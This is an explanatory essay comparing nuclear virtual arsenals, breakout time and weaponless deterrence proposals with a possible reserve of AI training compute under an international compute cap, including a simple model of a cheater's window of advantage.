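# Virtual nuclear arsenals and weaponless deterrence as models for a reserve of AI capacity

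## Basic ideas about breakout, rebuild capacity and compute caps

A virtual nuclear arsenal is a stock of separated weapon parts, or a capacity to produce weapons, that would let a state build working nuclear weapons within a known time. Strategists have discussed versions of this idea since 1946 as a way for states to give up assembled weapons and still deter each other. If every major power could rebuild, none would gain much by cheating on a ban, because the others would soon have weapons too. The writer Jonathan Schell argued for this "weaponless deterrence" in the 1980s, and Michael Mazarr edited a book on virtual arsenals in 1997. Critics replied that states would race to rearm as soon as a serious crisis began.

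The problem now has a counterpart in AI. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The parties would need a way to respond if a member cheats. One possible response is for each party to deliberately keep the means of resuming large-scale training, in balance with the others.

### Deterrence, breakout and breakout time

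Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by changing the costs and benefits they expect from it. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, distinguishes punishment, which makes an act costly, as a speeding fine does, from denial, which makes it likely to fail, as a burglar alarm does. Either way, the deterring party must be able to carry out its threat, and there must be some chance that it will. The other side must also believe that it will escape the penalty if it holds back. A driver who expected a fine at any speed would have no reason to slow down. Fuhrmann thinks states have little trouble meeting this last condition when they threaten nuclear retaliation, but that it can be a serious obstacle when they threaten to build weapons.

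Parties to a disarmament agreement need to deter breakout, which is an open or secret move by one of them to build what the agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long that move takes from the position the agreement permits. The usual example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited Iran's centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and its uranium stockpile so that Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before an interim deal in 2013, the figure had been two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official under President Obama, later wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment. By May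 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

These figures cover only the time needed to produce the uranium. In 2015 US intelligence agencies thought the rest of the work on a weapon would take Iran about a year, though Iran could do much of it while the centrifuges were running. The figures also assume that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors, but the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A breakout time therefore means little unless the reader knows which capability marks its end and which route it assumes.

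### Survivability and crisis stability

Survivability is the ability of a force, or of a reserve, to keep working after an attack. Deterrence depends on how many weapons an attacker expects to be left. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to the view, held by some people in the 1950s, that ten hydrogen bombs would be plenty to deter an attacker, because it assumed all ten would arrive. He argued that even if the defender kept its ten bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, a surprise attack would make it unlikely that the bombs reached their targets.

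Crisis stability is the condition in which a crisis gives no party a reason to arm or strike first. Suppose two hostile states each keep all their bombers on one open airfield. Each knows that whoever attacks first will destroy the other's force on the ground, so even a false alarm could start a war that neither wants. If both move their weapons to submarines, most of the pressure to strike first disappears. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described the aim as a retaliatory force that has less need to strike quickly to avoid destruction and less to gain from a sudden attack. RAND's *From Testing to Deploying Nuclear Forces* applied the same reasoning to India and Pakistan. If the two countries deployed nuclear weapons, their forces would probably not survive a first strike, which could make a crisis between them unstable.

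Preparations can alarm an enemy as much as weapons can. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) recalled two conflicting Cold War ideas about urgently readying forces in a crisis. One was that it should be unnoticeable, so as not to frighten the other side. The other was that it should be so conspicuous that the other side could see when it was not happening. He thought the experts came, on balance, to prefer as little mobilization as possible. That preference is hard to reconcile with any scheme built on rebuild capacity, which does nothing until someone mobilizes it.

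### Why dismantling weapons leaves the ability to make them

A state can take its warheads apart in front of inspectors and still know how to build them. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, argues that what people once built from scratch they can build again, and more easily, because everyone now knows that it works. Iran's history supports him. State Department officials judged that if Iran had gone back to the limits of the 2015 deal, its breakout time would have lengthened but stayed under a year, because its engineers had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. Inspectors could not have removed that experience when they counted and removed the machines.

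Materials are also hard to account for. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer compartment. He expected any "responsible" government to keep some fissile material within reach for a crisis, and to assume that other governments were doing the same.

"Does this state have the bomb?" is therefore a poor question. In a 1976 article, two years after India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, Schelling compared this question with asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that it doesn't really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The Swiss have very few full-time soldiers and rely on trained citizens whom the government can call up. Schelling thought that when people said India "had" the bomb, they meant that it had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make one, and that they hardly cared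 whether it had a finished weapon.

Schelling proposed describing a state's nuclear status as a schedule of how many weapons, of what explosive yield, the government could have by what date. Two states with no warheads can have different schedules. Suppose one has kept its weapon designers, a tested design and a stock of plutonium, and could have five weapons in a month and a hundred in a year. The other has power stations and good engineers, and could have its first weapon in two years. The United States, starting from nothing, took about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed that India, having built weapons before, might need a few weeks or less to rearm after disarming, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

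Breakout time is the first date on such a schedule, and the later dates can matter more. The Arms Control Association argues that one untested bomb has little security value, and that Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single weapon. Good schedules are also scarce. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan called the question of how quickly different governments could build a weapon exceedingly important and poorly understood.

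### Latent capacity and reserves

Latent capacity is the ability, gained through ordinary industry and knowledge, to build something forbidden. A country with nuclear power stations, chemical plants and physicists has some of it whatever its intentions. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, cites a 1997 estimate that at least three dozen countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons.

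A reserve is rebuild capacity that a party keeps as a matter of policy so that it can answer another party's breakout. Ford calls deliberate rebuild capacity "Tier One" and incidental capacity "Tier Two", and he expects them to differ in what they demand of a government and perhaps in how they affect a crisis. No state has yet kept a reserve in place of all its weapons, but the United States has kept a partial one alongside a live arsenal. From 1994 its stated policy was to cut deployed warheads while storing others as a hedge, and the Bush and Obama administrations hoped to replace some of the stored warheads with factories able to make new ones.

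The distinction between a reserve and latent capacity matters because parties to an agreement can declare, size and inspect a reserve and try to keep it equal on all sides, whereas latent capacity lies wherever industry happened to grow. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Japan holds tons of separated plutonium, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude nuclear device within a year. Chinese planners cannot tell from the plutonium whether anyone in the Japanese government also values it as a hedge.

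### What it takes to build a bomb

The hardest step toward a nuclear weapon is usually getting the fissile material, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power-station fuel contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons use about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so stockpiles at intermediate levels greatly shorten breakout time. The standard planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Engineers must then turn the gas into metal, machine a core, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly and very fast. They must also make the weapon small and light enough if it is to fit on a missile, and states have usually run several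 test explosions to get that far. The work after enrichment needs less industrial equipment and is easier to hide. A state that rebuilds a dismantled arsenal, a process called reconstitution, can skip any steps it has completed and preserved.

### What it takes to train a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one near the limit of what anyone can currently build. To train one, developers run large amounts of text and other data through a network and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its outputs improve. This requires specialized chips, data centers to house them and electricity to run them, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) groups together as compute. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Developers also need good data, efficient training methods and people who know how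 to use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research.

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips, working together without any loss of efficiency, would finish in a little over a day. Real runs are less efficient, but the breakout time for AI still depends heavily on how many chips a party already has.

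Running a model takes far fewer chips than creating it, and once the model exists it can run on just a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A bomb-maker needs new fissile material for every weapon, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

### What a compute cap would limit

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train an AI model, or on the chips a party may run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals, distinguishes limits on the total FLOP of a training run from limits on processing speed. It also distinguishes outright bans from rules that only require a license or monitoring. Among the proposals that give a figure for banned training runs, the figure ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

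Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want a cap because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think it could drive humanity extinct if developers built it before learning to control it. They say a halt would also reduce other dangers, including misuse, mass unemployment and war. The cap would have to bind rivals at the same time, because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

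They chose compute as the thing to limit largely because inspectors can find it. AI chips are expensive and specialized, a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and frontier training needs thousands of them in one place. In this respect chips resemble fissile material. Barnett, who works at the same institute, explains that the limit falls on training because, once a dangerous model exists, no one can prove to a rival that every copy is gone, and governments would have to watch even small groups of chips.

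Models would keep improving under a compute cap because data and methods would get better, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training run at the cap after three years would produce a model as capable as one that took 27 times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well.

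A cap would not remove the chips either. Their draft lets existing chips go on running existing models, because people benefit from those models. They acknowledge that a country that decided to break the agreement might move quickly with the hardware it had, whereas rebuilding could take a decade or more if everyone had scrapped the chips and the factories. In nuclear terms, such a cap leaves a very large latent capacity in place, and that capacity may grow. Gan points out that if the parties keep adding compute during a pause, a secret project needs less time each year to reach the forbidden level, which leaves the others less time to respond.

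The parties could rely on inspectors and sanctions to manage this capacity, or they could organize part of it into a reserve. The case for a reserve depends on the window of advantage, the time during which a cheater has the forbidden capability and the others do not. If every party could resume training within weeks, the window might be too short to justify the risk of cheating. But the same readiness would let any party cheat quickly, and would give each a reason to start as soon as it suspected another had. Schelling feared that such a race would come to preoccupy every former nuclear power. The question for AI is whether a balanced reserve would deter cheating on a compute cap or prepare the parties for a race to break it.

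## Proposals to deter with the capacity to rebuild weapons

The idea of keeping states' capacities to rebuild nuclear weapons in balance is almost as old as the weapons themselves. Its advocates have disagreed about what states should keep, who should own it, how quickly anyone should be able to use it, and whether some finished weapons should also stay in service. Anyone designing a reserve of AI capacity would face the same choices.

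### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. A board of five consultants did most of the committee's work. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium, its fissile material and every plant that could make such material, and would license safer activities to governments and companies.

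Any country that hosted one of the authority's plants could send in troops to seize it. The board did not think an international guard could stop a powerful state from doing so. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize those on theirs and be at no disadvantage. In 1946 the plants were all in the United States. Other countries could either trust the Americans to stay peaceful or start secret programs of their own, and the board wanted to remove the temptation to start such programs.

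The dangerous plants therefore had to be distributed among countries according to strategic balance. A host government could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity the plant generated, but a country could not have a plant merely because it was short of coal. The safer plants could be distributed on economic grounds, and the board suggested that countries might bid for them.

The board also wanted rearmament to be slow. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the authority keep stockpiles small, store material in forms unsuitable for bombs, and design its plants to pose as little danger as possible. After a seizure, the offending country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries would have that year to respond. Most later proposals kept the equality between rivals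 but gave up the long delay so that victims of cheating could respond quickly.

Even the equality would have taken years to reach, and under any plan that provides balance only at the end, the weaker side has to accept inferiority until then. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed along the way. The Soviet government could read that assurance too. The United States presented a version of the plan to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which failed.

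### Kahn's mobilization base and Schell's abolition

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and as both sides built up their arsenals, strategists largely forgot the idea of balanced plants. Herman Kahn, a strategist, revived part of it. In passages from 1960 and 1984 that Ford quotes, Kahn argued that a "mobilization base", meaning an industry ready to expand the armed forces, would make arms control safer. Soviet leaders who considered breaking a treaty would have to expect an arms race against an opponent already prepared for one. Kahn meant all kinds of military technology, and he assumed that both sides would keep their nuclear weapons. Like some other strategists, he worried that states without such weapons would race to rebuild them.

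Jonathan Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but abolition seemed to him to require a world government to enforce it, and hardly anyone wanted to found one. In *The Abolition* (1984) he proposed enforcing abolition through deterrence instead, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Since people could not forget how to build nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built an arsenal would have to expect the countries it threatened to build their own. The world would return to something like the Cold War standoff, and the cheater would have gained little.

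Schell's scheme relied on factories, which could produce weapons far sooner than anyone starting from equations. As Perkovich and Acton summarize it in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the former nuclear powers would keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants ready, and could have weapons again within weeks. The treaty would permit and regulate these preparations. Schell was therefore proposing a reserve, although his best-known sentence could equally describe the latent capacity of any industrial country.

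A quarter of a century later, in *The Power of Abolition*, Schell put more weight on political commitment, urging governments to adopt the goal of abolition first and work out the final steps on the way. He no longer treated zero weapons as the end. Because latent capacity would always remain, he wanted states to go on to steps "below zero" and finally make possession of a nuclear weapon a crime against humanity. He expected the great powers, once they were disarming themselves, to unite against smaller countries that held out. But if a country such as Russia broke the agreement, he saw no way to stop it except a return to nuclear arms. On this view, the capacity to rebuild is mainly insurance against a violator too strong for the others to coerce.

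### Virtual weapons after the Cold War

American defense planners returned to the idea around 1990, when they no longer knew which enemy to prepare for. In an unpublished paper that Ford quotes, the consultants Ted Gold and Rich Wagner recommended small standing forces backed by "virtual deployment". A government would develop a weapon until it was a known time away from deployment and hold it there, but could shorten or lengthen that time as threats changed. Gold and Wagner thought a potential weapon would influence rivals long before anyone deployed it, because rivals would see that a renewed build-up would gain them nothing. They were writing about armaments in general, but noted that some countries already seemed to run their nuclear weapons research this way.

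The next version came from role-playing exercises that RAND ran for the US Air Force. For *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) brought together more than 200 officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. In groups of six to twelve, they played advisers to the president in four crises, set in the collapsing Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Each group first wrote a memo on how to handle a change in someone's nuclear status, then another on what to do after a nuclear weapon had gone off. Finally, it went back to a time before the crisis and considered which policies might have prevented it.

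Many participants doubted that a world divided into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots" could last. Some of them favored what the study calls "virtual abolition". The major powers would keep only a small number of weapons to deter nuclear attacks on their homelands, and would deter breakout with a large capacity to produce more. Intrusive inspections would give warning, and the former major nuclear powers could use sanctions or conventional air strikes against a state that was building an arsenal. In a companion publication, Molander and Wilson put the capacity at many hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

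RAND did not recommend any of this. The researchers had hand-picked the participants and did not claim that the results were statistically meaningful, and the participants who liked virtual abolition wanted its costs and risks studied. One risk described in the study is that an aggressor might see how few weapons remained and conclude that it could secretly build a bigger arsenal. Supporters also had a motive that other countries would not share. Many of them suspected that American forces would do better in a war if neither side had nuclear weapons, and they assumed that the United States would keep its lead in conventional arms. Perkovich and Acton point out that many governments want nuclear disarmament partly to make American intervention harder.

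Michael Mazarr proposed a smaller and faster reserve in the journal *Survival* in 1995 and in the book he edited two years later. States would take their weapons apart and keep the pieces, including missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and even warheads. They could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. This is close to "de-alerting", which means taking weapons off ready status, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, suggests that one could regard either idea as a form of the other. The difference between Mazarr's parts and RAND's factories matters for keeping a balance, because inspectors who have counted the stored warheads know roughly how large an arsenal a state can rebuild at first, whereas a factory's output depends on how long it runs.

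### Rules for when a state may rearm

Earlier writers had said little about who would decide that a violation justified rearming. The question became more pressing in 2007, when former US secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger joined William Perry and Sam Nunn in calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. That year Ford, then a US official, said publicly that the capacity to rebuild would need to be part of deterring breakout from such a world. The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz discussed the subject at a Hoover Institution conference in November 2010. According to Ford, they viewed rebuilding capacity fairly favorably but thought it was not yet clear that a world without nuclear weapons could be strategically stable.

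The defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon drafted the most explicit rules. In Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010), he argues for dismantling nuclear weapons but against promising never to rebuild them. His treaty would give each party a right of temporary withdrawal, which it could use in response to any of four things:

- a proven nuclear violation by a threatening state
- a suspected nuclear violation that inspectors could not resolve
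- an advanced program to develop biological weapons
- an extremely threatening build-up of conventional forces by a major power.

A state that wanted to rearm would carry the burden of proof. It would present its case to the UN Security Council. It would also share sensitive intelligence with a contact group of countries with differing political outlooks, and the group would give an independent opinion. For the United States, O'Hanlon suggests a group that includes Brazil and India as well as close allies. Neither the Council nor the group could veto rearmament, so the final decision would rest with the government that felt threatened.

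O'Hanlon favors such permissive rules because he expects states in serious danger to break a stricter treaty. But the rules also weaken the deterrent, because complying would no longer protect a country from a rival's rearmament. The rival could rearm on suspicion or because the country had a large army, even if the country had built no nuclear weapon. To reduce this danger, O'Hanlon would delay serious work on a treaty until governments had largely settled the disputes over Taiwan, Kashmir, Israel, and Russia's relations with Georgia and Ukraine.

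### How the proposals compare

Ford's two tiers, deliberate and incidental capacity, help to sort these schemes. Schell, RAND's participants and Mazarr all wanted deliberate nuclear reserves. O'Hanlon wanted states to preserve their options for rebuilding, but also observed that the nuclear power industry would probably leave them within months of obtaining bomb material, whatever the treaty said. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan fits neither tier neatly, because it would have placed the plants deliberately but forbidden any government to own them. Fuhrmann has since extended Schell's phrase "weaponless deterrence" to incidental capacity. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* applies it to countries that have never had a bomb and use their ability to make one as leverage.

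| Proposal | What remains | Who keeps it | Time to rebuild | What it should deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Plants and small stockpiles; no national weapons | An international authority, on the soil of many countries | A year or more to reach militarily important numbers | Seizure of a plant by its host |
| Kahn, 1960 and 1984 | Industry ready to expand, beside a live arsenal | The United States | Fast enough to make a violation unprofitable | Soviet cheating on arms treaties |
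| Schell, 1984 | Fissile material, workers and factories; no weapons | Former nuclear powers | Weeks | Breakout from abolition |
| Gold and Wagner, 1990 | Weapons developed but not deployed, beside small forces | The United States | Adjustable | Treaty breakout and renewed build-ups |
| Millot and colleagues, 1993 | Production capacity and a small number of finished weapons | Major nuclear powers | Months, for hundreds to perhaps 2,000 weapons | Breakout; the finished weapons deter nuclear attack |
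| Mazarr, 1995 and 1997 | Separated parts, including warheads | Existing nuclear powers | Days or weeks, for a few dozen weapons | Much of what live arsenals deter now |
| O'Hanlon, 2010 | Options to rebuild; no weapons | Any party with the means | Months to recover bomb material | Nuclear violations, biological weapons, conventional build-ups |

The rebuild times range from days to more than a year. Perkovich and Acton reserve the term "virtual arsenal" for the fastest and call a capacity that needs months a "surge capability". They think the difference could matter to allies that now rely on American nuclear protection. These countries might go without their own weapons if the United States could rearm within weeks, but it is less clear that they would if it needed months. A slower reserve, however, leaves more time for diplomacy, which the consultants of 1946 valued.

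### The objection from disarmament advocates

Many people who want to abolish nuclear weapons dislike every proposal that keeps a reserve. The German political scientist Harald Müller, who has made their case most fully, argues in *The Importance of Framework Conditions* that the people looking after the reserve would have interests of their own, as weapons establishments always have. He expects them to ask for more money, push for faster rebuilding, and probably favor a return to real weapons. Each country's keepers could point to what the other's were doing. For AI, the obvious keepers would be the companies that train frontier models, and they would have commercial reasons to want the cap lifted.

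Müller's evidence comes from establishments that looked after live weapons, and a reserve might not give its keepers the same influence. Ford describes skeptics with the opposite worry, that a reserve in a disarmed world would lose the competition for money and talent and decay until it could no longer deter anyone. The keepers could gain influence in one country while the reserve decayed in another. Ford supposes that dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to maintain a reserve. If so, the balance would tilt toward dictatorships.

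Müller also thinks a reserve would keep governments thinking that nuclear war could come at any time. He thinks lasting disarmament depends on the great powers coming to regard war with each other as unthinkable, as France and Germany now do, but governments that maintain a reserve have to keep planning for such a war. He considers it a mistake to design the last stage of disarmament around today's fears, because the governments that eventually reach zero nuclear weapons may have concerns that nobody can now foresee. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to let foreign observers watch its military maneuvers, experts saw that this was important, but none of them predicted that the process would end in German reunification.

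Müller (2011), in *Enforcing the Rules in a Nuclear Weapon Free World*, also objects to the inequality of a reserve. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Müller argues that a reserve is incompatible with the disarmament promise and would not satisfy the countries without weapons, some of which would probably demand reserves of their own. He doubts that the nuclear powers would accept the arrangement either, since a government that believed it needed a reserve would more likely prefer to keep a handful of finished weapons.

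Müller counts separated plutonium as part of a virtual arsenal only where institutions and plans give it a military purpose, as in Russia but not in Switzerland. He would therefore dismantle those institutions along with the weapons. In place of a reserve, he proposes collective enforcement. If the International Atomic Energy Agency found that a state was close to a bomb, other states would be entitled to act in self-defense until the Security Council, or the General Assembly if a veto blocked the Council, organized a common response.

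This system would be most useful against a small or medium-sized violator. A great power could resist it, and in that case Schell saw no remedy but rearmament. Müller answers that the great powers must first form a "concert" like the one that kept peace among them in Europe after 1815, so that none of them would be tempted to break out. Much of their disagreement is about whether disarmament can wait for such a concert. Schell designed his 1984 scheme for rivals who still distrusted each other. Müller would tolerate a reserve only temporarily, with a clear plan for running it down.

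### The case for regulating what states will keep anyway

Defenders of a reserve reply that states will keep some ability to build weapons whatever a treaty says. According to figures Ford cites, 65 states were operating nuclear reactors by 1997, and 22 possessed or controlled separated plutonium. Achilles Zaluar, a Brazilian official writing in a personal capacity, considered the spread of virtual arsenals inevitable because every advanced industrial country would keep at least a theoretical ability to build a bomb. Perkovich and Acton add that countries giving up their weapons would probably insist on keeping some means to rebuild them, at least for a time. If so, a treaty banning reserves would give an advantage to whichever government hid its reserve best.

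Perkovich and Acton want the subject discussed openly. They want the nuclear powers to have their weapons establishments study what rebuild capacity they could tolerate in each other, and how inspectors could ensure that nobody used it to produce weapons. They take the complaint about inequality seriously, and agree that an arsenal its owner could restore in days or weeks has hardly been eliminated permanently. But they think other countries might accept reserves for a limited period, as one more step down from the thousands of weapons that exist now. Müller would allow something close to this.

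The argument from inevitability shows that some latent capacity will survive, but not that governments should stay able to rebuild weapons within a few weeks. The former nuclear powers' capacity might shrink if they did nothing to maintain it. Perkovich and Acton cite research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on the hands-on skills needed to make weapons, such as machining components, which workers learn from each other and cannot get from a manual. If a generation of machinists died without training successors, later ones would have to reinvent the craft. That loss would lengthen a government's breakout time, so a government with a reserve has to prevent it.

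Some writers think the dispute would resolve itself, because rivals who trusted each other enough to disarm would have little reason to race. Ford reports the obvious reply that the purpose of a reserve is to make disarmament possible without that trust. Acton (2016) notes that the idea appeals to the same "self-help" reasoning that people usually use against disarmament, in which each state must look after its own security. Ford thinks the ability to make new weapons can already replace some of those in storage, but in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, on his New Paradigms Forum website, he calls a world of former nuclear powers poised to rebuild "much more problematic".

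No country is close to trying weaponless deterrence. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, judge that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that no one can force them to. The case for keeping only the capacity to rebuild weapons therefore still depends on predictions about how a country tempted to cheat would expect its rivals to respond, and how soon.

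## How a threat to rebuild is meant to deter cheating

A government tempted to cheat on a nuclear ban has to estimate how long it would be the only one with nuclear weapons and what it could achieve in that time. Schell thought an honest estimate would deter it, because a breakdown of the ban would be "to no one's advantage" (a phrase from his book, quoted in The New York Review of Books). Whether he was right depends largely on timing, and a small model shows which delays matter.

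### The window of advantage

The model is an illustration made for this text, and the strategists did not use it. One party cheats, the others find out and rebuild, and nobody attacks anybody else's factories. It has four quantities, all in days:

- C is the time the cheater needs to build a usable nuclear force.
- D is the time from the start of the cheating until the others detect it.
- L is the time the others then take to decide to rebuild.
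- R is the time they need to rebuild.

The cheater finishes on day C. The others start rebuilding on day D + L and finish on day D + L + R. The window of advantage, W, is the time between the cheater's finishing date and theirs:

W = max(0, D + L + R − C)

If the others finish before the cheater does, W is zero. The threat to rebuild deters cheating when the cheater values what it can gain during W less than what it loses once the others have rearmed. It would then face hostile rivals with nuclear weapons, which it did not face before.

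Suppose the cheater and its rivals each need 180 days to build, inspectors detect the cheating after 60 days, and the rivals take another 30 days to decide to respond. The rivals start rebuilding on day 90 and finish on day 270. The cheater finishes on day 180, so it has a monopoly for 90 days.

Raising every party's readiness equally does not shorten the window as long as detection and decision take the same time as before. Suppose the parties maintain reserves that can produce weapons in 90 days instead of 180. The cheater now finishes on day 90 and the rivals on day 180, so the window is still 90 days. Whenever C and R are equal, they cancel out, which leaves W = D + L.

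Higher readiness does leave the rivals less time to act before the window opens. With the slower reserves, they have 120 days between detecting the violation and facing the cheater's weapons. They might spend 30 days deciding and the other 90 negotiating, imposing sanctions or threatening air strikes while their factories are at work. With the faster reserves, they can try other remedies only during the 30 days they spend deciding, because the cheater finishes on the day they start rebuilding. If everyone could build in 45 days, the cheater would finish before anyone noticed.

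McFarlane (1984), reviewing Schell's *The Abolition*, explains that Schell had earlier valued dismantling nuclear weapons because it put time between people and annihilation. Removing warheads from missiles delays their use by the time it takes to put them back, and taking the weapons apart delays it by months or years. A reserve that can rebuild them in weeks gives up much of that delay.

### Late detection

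Each day of delay in detecting the cheating adds a day to the window. If inspectors need 150 days instead of 60, the rivals in the first example start on day 180 and finish on day 360, and the window grows to 180 days. If nobody detects the cheating until the cheater announces its finished weapons, D equals C and the formula becomes W = L + R, or 210 days.

In this last case readiness does help, because halving both build times would cut the window from 210 days to 120. A fast reserve is therefore most useful to governments that expect inspections to fail. Those that trust the inspectors would do better with a slow one.

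| Case | Build time for both sides | Others start rebuilding | Cheater finishes | Others finish | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection after 60 days | 180 days | Day 90 | Day 180 | Day 270 | 90 days |
| Detection after 60 days, faster reserves | 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 180 | 90 days |
| Detection after 150 days | 180 days | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 360 | 180 days |
| No detection until the cheater announces | 180 days | Day 210 | Day 180 | Day 390 | 210 days |
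| No detection until the cheater announces, faster reserves | 90 days | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 210 | 120 days |

The cheater may also build faster than its rivals think. In his 2011 remarks on the New Paradigms Forum website, Ford pointed out that the nuclear powers have produced thousands of weapons' worth of material that probably no one can now reliably account for. Most of it was presumably lost in the crevices of old buildings or in the environment, but he doubted that anyone could safely assume so. Better future records would not resolve the doubt about past production. If a government had hidden enough plutonium to cut its build time to 30 days, while its rivals still needed 180, the window in the first example would grow from 90 days to 240.

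A government that had hidden finished warheads would have a monopoly from the first day of the ban. But threatening anyone with them would reveal them and give its rivals a reason to rebuild.

According to HSFK's *What if...?*, a summary of Müller's 2009 report for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, a world without nuclear weapons would be safer only if violations were always detected in time and had grave consequences for the violator. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace among the major powers since 1945, thought no ban could meet that condition. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he argued that because warheads are small enough to carry in a van or a small boat, some countries would be tempted to keep a few, which would give all the others a strong incentive to do the same. He expected any nuclear power with sensible leaders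 to cheat.

If Waltz was right about that, a cheater could not be sure it had a monopoly, because its rivals might have hidden weapons too. That uncertainty might make it cautious, but it would be worried about weapons its rivals already had, and the reserves would have added little to that worry.

### Whether a factory can deter anyone

Schell wrote that factory would deter factory. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, a chapter Ford quotes, Waltz (1997) replied that one factory cannot stop another from producing its goods, and that "only the products of factories can serve as instruments of deterrence."

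Waltz was right about the window before the rivals rebuild, when they have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Schell's argument was mostly about the years afterwards, when the cheater would face new arsenals. So they disagree mainly about whether a cheater could do something during the window that its rivals could not undo once they had rebuilt.

Waltz thought an aggressor could keep what it seized before its victim's nuclear weapons were ready. His example was an old Cold War scenario, the "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes a city such as Hamburg before the other side has mobilized, and then stops. Once the victim has its nuclear weapons ready, it must threaten a nuclear war to get the city back, and it would suffer terribly in that war itself. The aggressor knows that Hamburg is not worth that to the victim, so it keeps the city.

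Experts at the American weapons laboratories raised a similar worry when Ford interviewed them, that an aggressor might plan an attack to be over before the victim could rebuild. The aggressor would not have to break the nuclear ban, since its ordinary army might be enough. The victim would start deciding whether to rebuild on the day of the attack, and with the delays in the first example it would have no nuclear weapons for the next 210 days. Even a reserve that needed only a few weeks might be too slow for a short war over a border province.

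Ford acknowledges that finished weapons do not reliably deter small attacks either. Few people believed that the United States would start a nuclear war over a minor border incident. But an aggressor can never be certain that a state with finished weapons won't use them, while it can be fairly sure that a state with only a factory won't hit it with a nuclear weapon within a month.

### What a few hidden weapons are worth

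Ten hidden warheads would give their owner a monopoly if no one else had any, but they would add less than one percent to an arsenal of 1,500, and a rival with a similar arsenal could ignore them. In 1960, in passages that Ford quotes, Kahn concluded that parties can correct a violation only if its military effect is small compared with the forces that everyone already has. He thought total disarmament was almost "absolutely dependent upon there being a zero rate of violation", which he considered very unlikely. He expected governments to hide some weapons or components in case others were doing so. He therefore thought moderately large arsenals could be more stable than very small ones.

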